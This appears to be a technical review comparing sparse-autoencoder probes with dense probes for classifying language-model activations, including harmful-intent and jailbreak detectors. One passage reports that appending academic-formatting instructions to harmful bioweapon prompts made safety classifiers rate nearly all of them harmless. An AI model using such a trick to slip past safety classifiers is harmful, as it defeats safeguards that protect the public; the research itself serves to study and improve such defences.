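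One possible reason was that Google DeepMind had trained the SAEs on ordinary text rather than real conversations, so they might have lacked latents for things that matter in chat. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chats the model had produced. This closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single latent now came close in some cases. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch gave similar results. So did adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training data, which makes it less likely that a lack of relevant data explains the remaining gap.

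Smith and colleagues' dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions also fell short of a dense probe on the original activations. Their AUC was lower by:

| SAE | Training data | Test data, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dense probe on the original activations had an AUC of 0.999, so it ranked about one pair of prompts in 1,000 wrongly. Subtracting the losses in the last column gives AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.96 for the probes on the reconstructions, which ranked about one pair in 20 and one in 25 wrongly.

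The limit on latents cannot explain this loss, because these probes had no such limit. The SAE must have discarded or distorted relevant information. It may have dropped part of the signal the dense probe relies on, a part that is redundant on familiar prompts. Or it may reconstruct jailbreak prompts less accurately overall because they differ from its training data. The loss was nearly invisible on data from the training distribution, so a developer who tested only on that data would have thought the SAE had kept everything that mattered.

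The comparison also understates what the SAE contributed, because Smith and colleagues trained these probes after removing the formatting cues they had found through its latents. A dense probe trained on the original prompts would presumably have learned those cues and generalised worse. Smith and colleagues thought they might have found the cues without an SAE, given more time.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

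The earliest of the positive results came from Anthropic in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They compared a classifier on SAE latents with one on raw activations, in both an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each classifier used the highest value that each latent or activation entry reached anywhere in the prompt. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting.

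On artificially generated test prompts, the latents did as well as the raw activations or slightly better. Raw activations did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human". The latents had their largest advantage on shifted data. When the researchers translated one of the test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, the classifier using latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations.

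That result conflicts with the losses on translated prompts in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. The Anthropic team had trained the SAE on data that was 90% biology, so its latents for this subject were probably unusually good. They also looked at the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used one token. They tested only one topic, so the result may not generalise.

Even here, the classifier on latents relied partly on concepts irrelevant to the task. It heavily weighted a latent that fires on instructions about academic formatting, because such instructions mostly came with harmless prompts in the training data. Bricken and colleagues exploited this by adding formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each. Both classifiers rated almost all 900 as harmless. The latent helped the researchers discover the weakness, but limiting a classifier to interpretable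 latents did not remove it.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents don't explain. It did about as well as the others. They did not look into why, but suggested that the SAE's activity penalty makes its latents too weak, leaving a little of every feature in the error. If a latent reproduces 80% of a feature's strength, the other 20% remains in the error. A linear classifier can make up for the smaller values with larger weights, so it loses nothing unless other variation obscures the signal. The part of an activation that a dictionary leaves out can therefore still contain much of the information a probe uses.

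### How pooling changes the win rate

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline explained much of Anthropic's result. Taking each latent's maximum over the prompt makes sense because a latent is supposed to represent one thing. An individual entry of an activation usually doesn't represent anything, so its maximum can be misleading.

Suppose each token's activation has two entries, and a token is dangerous when the first entry exceeds the second. A harmful prompt has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a harmless prompt has two with activations (2, 2) and (0, 2). Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens gives (2, 2) for both prompts, so no classifier on the pooled activations can distinguish them. A latent that computes the first entry minus the second, with negative results set to zero, reaches 2 in the harmful prompt and stays at 0 in the harmless one.

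This kind of pooling isn't always useless: in Anthropic's experiments it helped the raw activations on the generated prompts. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests it worked poorly. They therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens to use. It computes

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}},$$

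where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ gives every token a score, as in an ordinary dense probe, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much each token counts. Training sets both. In the example, if $\mathbf{v} = (1, -1)$ and $\mathbf{q}$ is a large multiple of it, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. The harmful prompt then scores about 2 and the harmless one about 0, so this baseline separates them without an SAE.

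For this comparison the researchers drew 60 of their datasets at random and let each SAE probe use 128 latents. The share of datasets on which the SAE probe won depended heavily on who was allowed to pool:

| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooling, whichever validates better | Last token or learned pooling, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

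The win rate rises ninefold from the first row to the second, and someone who ran only the second comparison might credit the SAE. More than half of that rise disappears when the baseline can also pool. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that learned pooling might improve both of their classifiers.

None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of datasets out of 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, and no other total up to 60 fits all three, so some datasets were probably left out of the count. If so, pooling let SAE probes win on eight more datasets, and the better baseline reduced that gain to three. With counts this small, the exact percentages deserve little weight. But two equally good methods would each win about half the time, ignoring ties, and SAE probes won far less often than that even when only they could pool.

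### Using every latent at once

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found a larger advantage for SAEs. They used three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They added up each latent's activity over all of a text's tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1, and a 0 otherwise. Then they trained logistic regression on the full list, which had up to 131,072 entries.

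Each classifier's score is its F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the positives and raises few false alarms. On toxic text, classifiers using the full set of latents scored 0.85 to 0.90, and a dense probe on the last token scored 0.80 to 0.85. Probes on the few latents with the largest mean differences scored only 0.75 to 0.80.

The dense probe was again at a disadvantage because it used only one token, while the SAE classifier used all of them. The extra tokens may not fully explain the gap between the two, since the SAE features also usually outperformed a word-count classifier that Gallifant and colleagues tested, which uses every word of the text. A dense probe with learned pooling on the same texts would have shown how much of the gap came from the extra tokens.

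The advantage was also less consistent when they trained in one language and tested in another. The full set of latents had the highest peak scores in that setting, but its scores varied widely, and small sets of latents averaged higher.

Converting latents to ones and zeros made the results worse in Kantamneni and colleagues' own pooled experiment. This was only a partial replication, because they took maxima instead of sums and kept 128 latents instead of the whole dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that both teams examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot account for their disagreement. Separating the causes would require both experiments to use the same model, data, selection of latents and classifier.

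When a classifier on the whole dictionary beats a dense probe, though, the result is weaker evidence that the latents are the model's true variables than it seems. The argument for SAE probes was that a few latents capture the few concepts that matter. A classifier on the whole dictionary doesn't test that argument, because it has far more weights than a dense probe. In Gallifant and colleagues' results on toxic text, only the classifiers restricted to a few latents lost to the dense probe.

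### A latent and its mislabelled sentences

The most striking individual success for an SAE in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was on CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in the SAE with a million latents seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, with a test AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences whose labels didn't match its output looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which was labelled "grammatical".

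To check the labels, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote. The vote differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check with native English speakers. The researchers then used the original labels to train a classifier on the one latent, a probe on 128 latents and a logistic regression on the activations. All three were about equally accurate overall when measured against the majority vote. On the sentences where the majority vote differed from CoLA's label, the single latent did best and the logistic regression worst, by a considerable margin.

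This looks like the benefit predicted by the argument for SAEs, that a concept learned without labels resists errors in them, but the comparison favours any classifier that follows the original labels loosely. The right answer on a mislabelled sentence is the opposite of its label, so a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0% on these sentences, and a coin flip would score 50%. Since the classifiers were about equally accurate overall, the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences. For example, if a quarter of the sentences are mislabelled and both classifiers are right on 75% of all sentences, a latent that gets 50% of the mislabelled sentences right gets 83% of the others right, while a logistic regression that gets 20% of the mislabelled sentences right gets 93% of the others right.

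The language models' verdicts may also be wrong. The latent and the language models' vote both treated a sentence ending with "seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical. English allows that word order, though it is rare, so the original label seems correct. The latent may respond more to odd-sounding English than to grammatical errors, and the language models may too.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could expose the bad labels too. They listed the sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently called ungrammatical. Most of these were also mislabeled, and the sentence about tobacco appeared on both lists. Similarly, in a dataset of human and AI text, a latent for punctuation led them to a flaw that the baseline also revealed. They still thought the SAE made such flaws considerably easier to find, partly because public tools already provide descriptions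 of its latents.

### Newer SAEs and a newer model

Later SAE designs have not done much better on the same 113 datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design and tested it with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. It outperformed older SAEs on the sparse probing tasks in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. The size of an improvement can therefore depend on which classification tasks are used, and an SAE that improves on older ones may still do worse than dense probes.

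Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objects that the earlier evaluations mostly used clean labels and data with little shift, and so may underestimate how well SAEs work in real use. The objection is partly fair for the shifted-data test with eight tasks, but it doesn't fit the rest of the evidence well, because Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels and Smith and colleagues built their experiment around unfamiliar jailbreaks.

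Most of these comparisons used models from 2024. On the newer Gemma 3 4B, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared a Gemma Scope SAE with an untrained dictionary built from the activation's raw dimensions. Averaged over four classification datasets, the best single SAE latent had an accuracy of 0.891, and the best single element of the untrained dictionary had 0.837. The difference of 0.054, with a margin of error of 0.028, suggests that training an SAE concentrates useful information into single latents. The result does not show how those latents compare with a dense probe, which can combine all the raw dimensions.

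## How a dictionary of true features could lose to a probe

Even if an SAE recovered a language model's variables exactly, a sparse probe on its latents could do worse than a dense probe. The case for sparse probes also requires that the encoder reads the variables correctly, that the label depends on only a few of them, that a sparse probe avoids spurious cues, and that the training data leave room for improvement.

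### When the label is not the model's concept

The people who build a benchmark decide what counts as harmful, and the model may classify some cases differently. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which correlates 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. An SAE that recovered this model's variables would have a latent for schmarmful intent and none for harmful intent. The commenter thought interpretability researchers should want to find the schmarmful concept, since it is the one that would help them predict what the model does.

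A correlation of 0.98 is low enough to matter here because the scores in the comparison with the dense probe were very close to the ceiling. If both concepts are yes-or-no and each applies to half of the prompts, a correlation of 0.98 means they disagree on 1% of prompts. A latent that tracks the model's concept perfectly then has an AUC of 0.99 on the benchmark's labels. Smith and colleagues' dense probe had an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so the model's true variable would rank about ten times as many pairs wrongly.

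The disagreement could also grow when the data change. Two nearly identical concepts are most likely to disagree on unusual cases, such as harmless requests that contain alarming text, and the final test included many of these. If the concepts disagreed on 10% of the new prompts in each class, the latent's AUC would fall to 0.90, even though it tracked the model's concept as well as before.

A dense probe can do better than a single latent because it can combine the model's concept with anything else in the activation that helps predict where the benchmark's labels differ from that concept. A probe on 20 latents can do this too, if predicting those differences takes only a few variables. The mismatch between the labels and the model's concept therefore explains why single latents lost better than it explains why larger sparse probes did.

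Smith and colleagues considered a version of this explanation, in which harmful intent is a fuzzy concept that depends on the labellers' values. They noted that it would then be surprising for dense probes to generalise so well. The training prompts and the unfamiliar prompts came from different collections, so a probe that had learned one group's idiosyncratic way of separating harmful from harmless prompts should have misclassified prompts from another. The dense probes made almost no such mistakes. Something close to the benchmark's concept must therefore be readable from the activations, though this doesn't show that the model uses it as a variable.

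A loss of this kind counts against a dictionary's usefulness, at least for anyone who wants to detect harmful rather than schmarmful intent, but not against its faithfulness. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts people already know but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this difference reconciles the negative and positive results. Probing with labels means acting on a known concept, so on their account the losses are unsurprising. But success at discovery would also show usefulness rather than faithfulness, because a dictionary could suggest interesting new concepts that the model never uses.

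### When the label depends on many variables

A sparse probe can also fail on a label that the model's variables determine completely. For example, a model might have 201 independent features, each present with probability 1/2 and each with its own direction at right angles to the others. An SAE could find all 201 directions and read each feature without error. The label is whether more than half of the features are present.

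A single latent is almost useless here. One feature can decide the label only when the other 200 split evenly, which happens with probability

$$\binom{200}{100}\Big/2^{200} \approx 0.056.$$

In that case the latent is always right. Otherwise the other features have already settled the label, and the latent is right half of the time. Its accuracy is therefore $0.056 + 0.5 \times 0.944$, or about 53%. With $k$ latents, the best rule is a majority vote among them, and a normal approximation gives an accuracy of roughly

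$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{201}}.$$

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 latent | 53% |
| 16 latents | 59% |
| 128 latents | 79% |
| Dense probe | 100% |

The dense probe gets every case right if it adds up all 201 directions with ideal weights and checks whether the total exceeds 100.5. A real probe has to estimate those weights. If it weights each direction by the difference in means between the positive and negative examples, it would reach about 84% accuracy with 1,024 training examples and no other variation in the activations. This is still higher than a probe on 128 latents could reach with perfect weights.

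The dictionary in this example is flawless, and the only false assumption is that the label depends on a few variables. Many of the labels in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection could be somewhat like the one in this example. For instance, whether a headline ran on the front page probably depends on its subject, its tone and much else. Smith and colleagues read that study as finding that SAE probes did better on simple datasets with a single highly relevant latent than on subtler ones, as one would expect if subtle labels depend on many variables.

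A bad dictionary can produce the same pattern. If an SAE scatters one of the model's variables over 50 latents, accuracy will also rise slowly as the probe uses more of them. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ can help distinguish the cases, because it isn't limited to a few latents. In the example with 201 features, the reconstruction is exact, so this probe would also score 100%. If a probe on the reconstruction does worse than one on the activation, the number of relevant variables can't be the whole explanation.

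### When the variables are finer than the task

One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. A single latent, which seemed to fire on mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on held-out prompts. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

They first suspected that SAE probes transferred badly because the probes relied on spurious latents. To test this, they found the eight latents with the largest mean differences for each of three tasks with poor transfer. One language model described the latents, another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, and they built probes on only the most relevant latents. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. They concluded that the third task, recognising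 politicians, needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the drop between familiar and shifted data, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

Next they looked at the "living room" latent itself and had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and it did not fire at all on the French one. (It must have responded to something in the French prompts, since a latent that never fired would have had an AUC of 0.5.)

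This could happen with a faithful dictionary. A model that predicts text has to keep track of the language as well as the subject. It might well have one variable for the English phrase, another for the French phrase and a third for the idea of a living room in any language. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for each. On English training data, the English latent and the general latent separate the prompts equally well, so the mean-difference rule picks whichever has the larger activations. If that is the English one, the probe fails in French. The false premise in this case is that a sparse probe picks up true signal more readily than spurious cues. The English latent matches a true variable, but that variable combines the subject with a spurious cue, the language, which is the same throughout the training data.

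It could equally happen with an unfaithful dictionary. Suppose the model represents the idea of a living room, English and French as three separate variables, with directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The SAE has merged two of them into a latent that points along the diagonal between "living room" and "English", which the sparsity penalty favours for the same reason that it favoured "blue square" over "blue" and "square". Measuring along this diagonal gives:

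| Sentence | Measurement |
|---|---|
| English, with the phrase | 1.41 |
| English, without it | 0.71 |
| French, with the phrase | 0.71 |
| French, without it | 0 |

The encoder has to subtract at least 0.71 from every measurement to keep the latent from activating on ordinary English sentences, and this also keeps it from activating on the French phrase. A dense probe trained on the same English sentences avoids this problem. All the sentences contain the "English" direction, so that direction doesn't help tell them apart, and the probe learns the "living room" direction, which carries over to French.

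Both accounts predict a latent that is excellent in English and poor in French, so we can't use the two AUCs to tell which is right. Good transfer by a dense probe would show only that the English and French activations share a relevant direction, which both accounts allow. To choose between them, we would have to find out which variable the later layers use. If the later layers use the idea of a living room separately from the language, changing the activation along the shared direction should change how the model continues both English and French text about living rooms. If they use a variable for the English phrase, there should also be a direction that changes only the English continuations.

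Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent task could have the same problem. Its unfamiliar prompts used jailbreaks that did not appear in training. If a model had separate variables for different styles of jailbreak, a sparse probe would learn only the styles in its training data and would fail on new ones, even if the latents were perfectly faithful.

### When the directions are right but the encoder is wrong

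A probe on latents uses the activations that the encoder computes, and these can be inaccurate even if every direction in the dictionary is correct.

A dictionary of true features could lose to a probe partly because a feature's own direction is often not the best one to measure along. StefanHex, in *StefanHex's Shortform*, explains this with an example from the paper *Geometry of Truth*. Activations for true and false statements differ along a "truth" direction, but they also vary along a second direction that is unrelated to truth and not at right angles to the truth direction. The best classifier measures at right angles to this second direction to cancel its effect, so it does not point along the truth direction.

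For instance, suppose the two directions are 60° apart. True statements have +1 along the truth direction and false ones have −1, while the unrelated feature is +3 or −3 with equal probability. Measuring along the truth direction picks up half of the unrelated feature, because cos 60° = 0.5. True statements then measure 2.5 or −0.5, and false ones 0.5 or −2.5, so the AUC is only 0.75. Measuring at right angles to the unrelated direction gives 0.87 for every true statement and −0.87 for every false one, so the AUC is 1. The dense probe wins by using this second direction, which is not the feature's. StefanHex adds that the difference between the average true and the average false activation would recover the truth direction exactly in this case.

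An SAE's encoder does not have to measure along the decoder's directions, so training can teach it to cancel some overlap. But when a model has more features than dimensions, no direction is in general at right angles to all the other features. The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each activation. With the directions fixed, and leaving out the offsets, one looks for the strengths

$$\mathbf{z}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}}\ \tfrac12\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

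which is close to the SAE's own training loss but applies to one activation at a time. A standard method starts with every strength at zero and repeats the step

$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow S\big(\mathbf{z} + \eta\,(\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}})^{\top}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z})\big).$$

The bracket on the right is the part of the activation that the current strengths don't explain. The step measures this remainder along every direction, adds a fraction $\eta$ of each measurement to that direction's strength, and then applies $S$, which moves each strength slightly towards zero.

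The first step has the same form as a simple SAE encoder. It measures the activation along each direction and suppresses small results. The later steps correct its mistakes. For example, suppose two feature directions are 60° apart and an activation contains only the first feature, at strength 1. With $\eta = 2/3$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the first step gives strengths of 0.67 and 0.33, even though the second feature is absent. The next two steps give 0.78 and 0.22, then 0.85 and 0.15, and the values approach 1 and 0.

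Amortised inference uses one fixed encoder for all inputs instead of solving each case separately. The difference between the answers these two methods give is the amortisation gap. The gap may be small on data like the training data, but it can widen when features appear in new combinations, because training fits the encoder to the combinations that usually occur.

#### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

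In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much of SAEs' trouble comes from this gap. They created artificial activations by using a random matrix to mix known variables into fewer dimensions. Only a few variables were active at a time, with values between 0 and 1. The label was whether the first variable exceeded 0.5. During training, this variable appeared only with others from the first half of the list. In the out-of-distribution test, it appeared only with variables from the second half.

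A small example had three variables in two dimensions, with two variables active at once. Even SAEs trained with full supervision could not reconstruct the combination missing from training, but solving for each activation separately recovered all three variables. This suggests that an encoder can cause failure by itself.

In the larger experiments, though, the main problem was the dictionary, not the encoder. The researchers kept the trained SAEs' dictionaries but replaced their encoders with FISTA, a faster version of the step-by-step method. Whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own output, it did not meaningfully improve the recovery of the true variables, because many of the SAEs' directions were substantially wrong. When the researchers gave FISTA the true dictionary, probes on its output were right on about 97% of the new combinations, at every size from 50 to 10,000 variables.

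They also tried learning a dictionary without an encoder, by alternating between solving for the strengths and updating the directions. This worked well with up to 500 variables. A probe on the resulting strengths had an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the activations. With 10,000 variables, the average correlation between recovered and true variables fell to about 0.3, and the method did worse than the linear probe.

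More data helped this method but not SAEs. In a setting with 100 variables, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, its average correlation with the true variables rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 with 1,000 training examples. SAE probes trailed linear probes however many examples they had. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery became possible at roughly $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions, for $k$ active variables out of $m$. That is 46 here, so 47 dimensions were barely enough. For a million features with 100 active, the formula gives about 1,840 dimensions, which is double their rough figure of 920 but well below the 4,096 of a typical activation.

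These experiments weaken the case that SAEs lose to probes because of a poor encoder rather than a wrong dictionary. If SAEs trained on language models are like those in the synthetic tests, their directions are wrong too, and their losses to probes do reflect an unfaithful dictionary. The main uncertainty is how far these results carry over to language models, since the artificial activations fit the superposition formula exactly, with random directions and no hierarchy among the variables.

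On real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare only task scores. They used eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench:

| Probe on | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Dictionary learned without an encoder | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the dictionary learned without an encoder beat the SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. Its average lead over raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points for both models. The method changes both the directions and the way of reading them, so these results can't show which change helped. The test data also came from the same source as the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody has yet tested real text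 under the conditions in which their SAEs failed on synthetic data.

### When there is enough data without the dictionary

A good inductive bias helps when several answers fit the training examples. With enough examples, a method without the bias finds the same answer. Suppose each activation contains 100 independent features of value +1 or −1, along orthogonal directions, and the label depends on one of them. With 20 examples, the chance that any of the other 99 features always matches the label or always has the opposite sign is about 1 in 5,000. A probe on one latent will therefore almost certainly pick the right feature and classify everything correctly.

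A dense classifier that weights each direction by its mean difference also puts small accidental weights on the other 99 directions. Its accuracy is about 67% with 20 examples and about 99.9% with 1,000, so the true dictionary's advantage shrinks from 33 percentage points to 0.1.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the inductive bias of SAEs "marginal" when data are plentiful. But plentiful data alone could only erase the advantage of SAE probes, not make them worse than other probes. It also can't explain why SAE probes showed no average advantage with few examples. That result must have another cause, such as labels that depend on many variables or latents that don't match the model's variables.

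### Four explanations for the DeepMind result

Smith and colleagues proposed four explanations for why their sparse probes transferred worse than dense ones. They differ in whether the dictionary is to blame, and each makes some predictions that the others do not:

| Explanation | Is the dictionary at fault? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few of the model's concepts | No | A probe on the reconstruction matches a dense probe, and better SAEs do not help sparse probes |
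| The SAE has not learned the relevant concepts cleanly | Yes | Better SAEs for the same model give better sparse probes |
| The dictionary lacks some relevant directions | Yes | A probe on the reconstruction does worse, and the reconstruction error contains the missing signal |
| Latents represent spurious cues as well as they represent the true signal | No | Removing the latents for those cues closes the gap |

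Probes on the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.048 of AUC on unfamiliar prompts. A faithful and complete dictionary with a good encoder would not have caused this loss, so neither the complexity of harmful intent nor spurious cues among the latents can be the only cause. Training a probe on the reconstruction error and testing it on the unfamiliar jailbreaks would show whether the SAE left out the signal.

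Further training on chats closed about half of the gap between sparse and dense probes, but it reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. If that difference is real, the extra training mostly gathered information into fewer latents and restored little of what was missing. This would fit the explanation that the original latents were not clean, for example because of feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its direction. But Smith and colleagues warn that their setup may have been very noisy, because many of their training variations made no clear difference.

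If spurious latents were the cause, they thought, SAEs could be promising for probing once those latents were pruned. They had in effect already done this by cleaning up the formatting cues in the data, which also helped the dense probe. A gap remained, and the small gains from pruning in Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks also suggest that pruning alone isn't enough. Marks considers this kind of experiment a fairer test of interpretability than the original one. When a person chooses a probe's latents by their meaning, the probe gets something from the dictionary that a dense probe can't have, whereas an automatic rule that limits the probe to a few latents doesn't use their meaning.

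Smith and colleagues saw missing directions and unclean latents as signs that researchers were not yet good enough at training SAEs. They saw the complexity of harmful intent as a sign of a fundamental problem with the method. But only the first two problems, which they hoped to fix, would mean that the dictionary had failed to capture the model's variables.

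## How a dictionary of wrong features could score well

A latent helps a probe if it correlates with the label, whether or not it matches a variable in the model's computation. Researchers have tested this by building SAEs with random parts and by training SAEs on the activations of untrained networks.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues had found that SAEs trained on synthetic data could reconstruct it fairly well while missing most of the true features. They wanted to know whether the usual scores would reveal such a failure in a real language model. If the scores reflect what an SAE has learned, then preventing it from learning should lower them sharply. They built three frozen baselines:

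- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that training can't change. The encoder still learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training may turn each one by up to 37°, which keeps its cosine similarity to the starting direction (the cosine of the angle between them) at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder measures the activation along random directions that stay fixed. Training sets only the thresholds at which latents become active, and the decoder.

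Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for one common SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces. The probing scores are accuracies, so guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing the latents alters one fact in the model's output without altering related facts.

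| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They also scored how interpretable the latents were. A language model described each of 200 latents from the texts that activated it most. A second copy read 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and used the description to guess which ones did. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. For the soft-frozen decoder, the abstract gives 0.87 and the main text 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

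The abstract compares random SAEs with trained ones using figures from two kinds of random SAE. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72. Neither came close to the trained SAE on all three measures, because the soft-frozen decoder did clearly worse at probing, especially with five latents, and the frozen decoder did much worse at editing.

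The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.5 that an edit that did nothing would get. This is because the score averages how often an edit changes the fact it should change and how often it leaves the other facts alone. One of the frozen SAEs on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design.

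#### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen decoder after observing how an ordinary SAE trains. The SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. The researchers suspected that SAEs get most of their performance by making tiny adjustments to these directions rather than finding new ones.

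To support this, they calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within 37° of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 1 in $10^{315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder must succeed by combining almost random directions.

But a latent can pick up a lot of a feature without coming that close to it. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature and turns towards it as far as the limit allows reaches a similarity of

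$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6,$$

which is about 29 times as large. The soft-frozen decoder could therefore contain blurred versions of many learned features, and its encoder can learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, its score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 on probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 on editing. They take this as evidence that the scores depend little on what the SAE has learned. It is also what one would expect if a small turn were enough to learn something useful, since a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.31 under the stricter limit.

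#### What the frozen decoder shows

The frozen decoder is better evidence that wrong directions can score well, because its directions stay fixed during training. They still carry some information about the activations, though. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so more of them point in directions where activations vary a lot. With directions drawn uniformly, the accuracy of the one-latent probe was 0.67 instead of 0.69.

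But a probe on latents depends only on the encoder, which was trained here. The result therefore shows that an SAE with a random dictionary can score well on probing, but it leaves open whether it matters when the latents fire. Freezing the encoder tests that more directly, and accuracy was lower, at 0.64.

Fully trained SAEs had a larger advantage in other comparisons. At layer 19 of Gemma, the one-latent probe had an accuracy of 0.81 on the fully trained SAE and 0.73 on the SAE with a frozen decoder. Across both language models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each variant had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines were as good as the fully trained SAEs.

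Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs may represent a concept by a group of latents rather than a single one. They reply that even with five latents, the best baseline was only 3.0% to 7.9% below the trained SAE. But the largest of these gaps is between accuracies of 0.90 and 0.83, so the probe on the baseline made 1.7 times as many errors. Training evidently gives an SAE something that the random versions lack, but the baselines still undermine the inference from a decent score to a correct dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues similarly call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the same three baselines and report the gap on each measure.

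### Why random latents can classify text

A random latent can be useful because the activation it reads is already informative. Suppose the positive and negative examples of some label differ by a shift of five standard deviations along one direction in activation space, and the activations otherwise vary equally in all directions. If a classifier measures along a direction whose cosine similarity to the relevant one is $c$, and puts its threshold halfway between the two groups, its accuracy is

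$$\Phi(2.5\,c),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A perfect dense probe has $c = 1$ and an accuracy of 99%.

A random direction has a small $c$, but an SAE offers many of them, and the labelled examples tell the probe which one to use. How well the best one does depends on how many dimensions the activations really vary in:

| Direction measured | Cosine similarity | Accuracy |
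|---|---|---|
| Best of 73,728 random ones, variation in all 2,304 dimensions | 0.09 | 59% |
| Typical random one, variation in only 100 dimensions | 0.07 | 57% |
| Best of 73,728 random ones, variation in only 100 dimensions | 0.43 | 86% |

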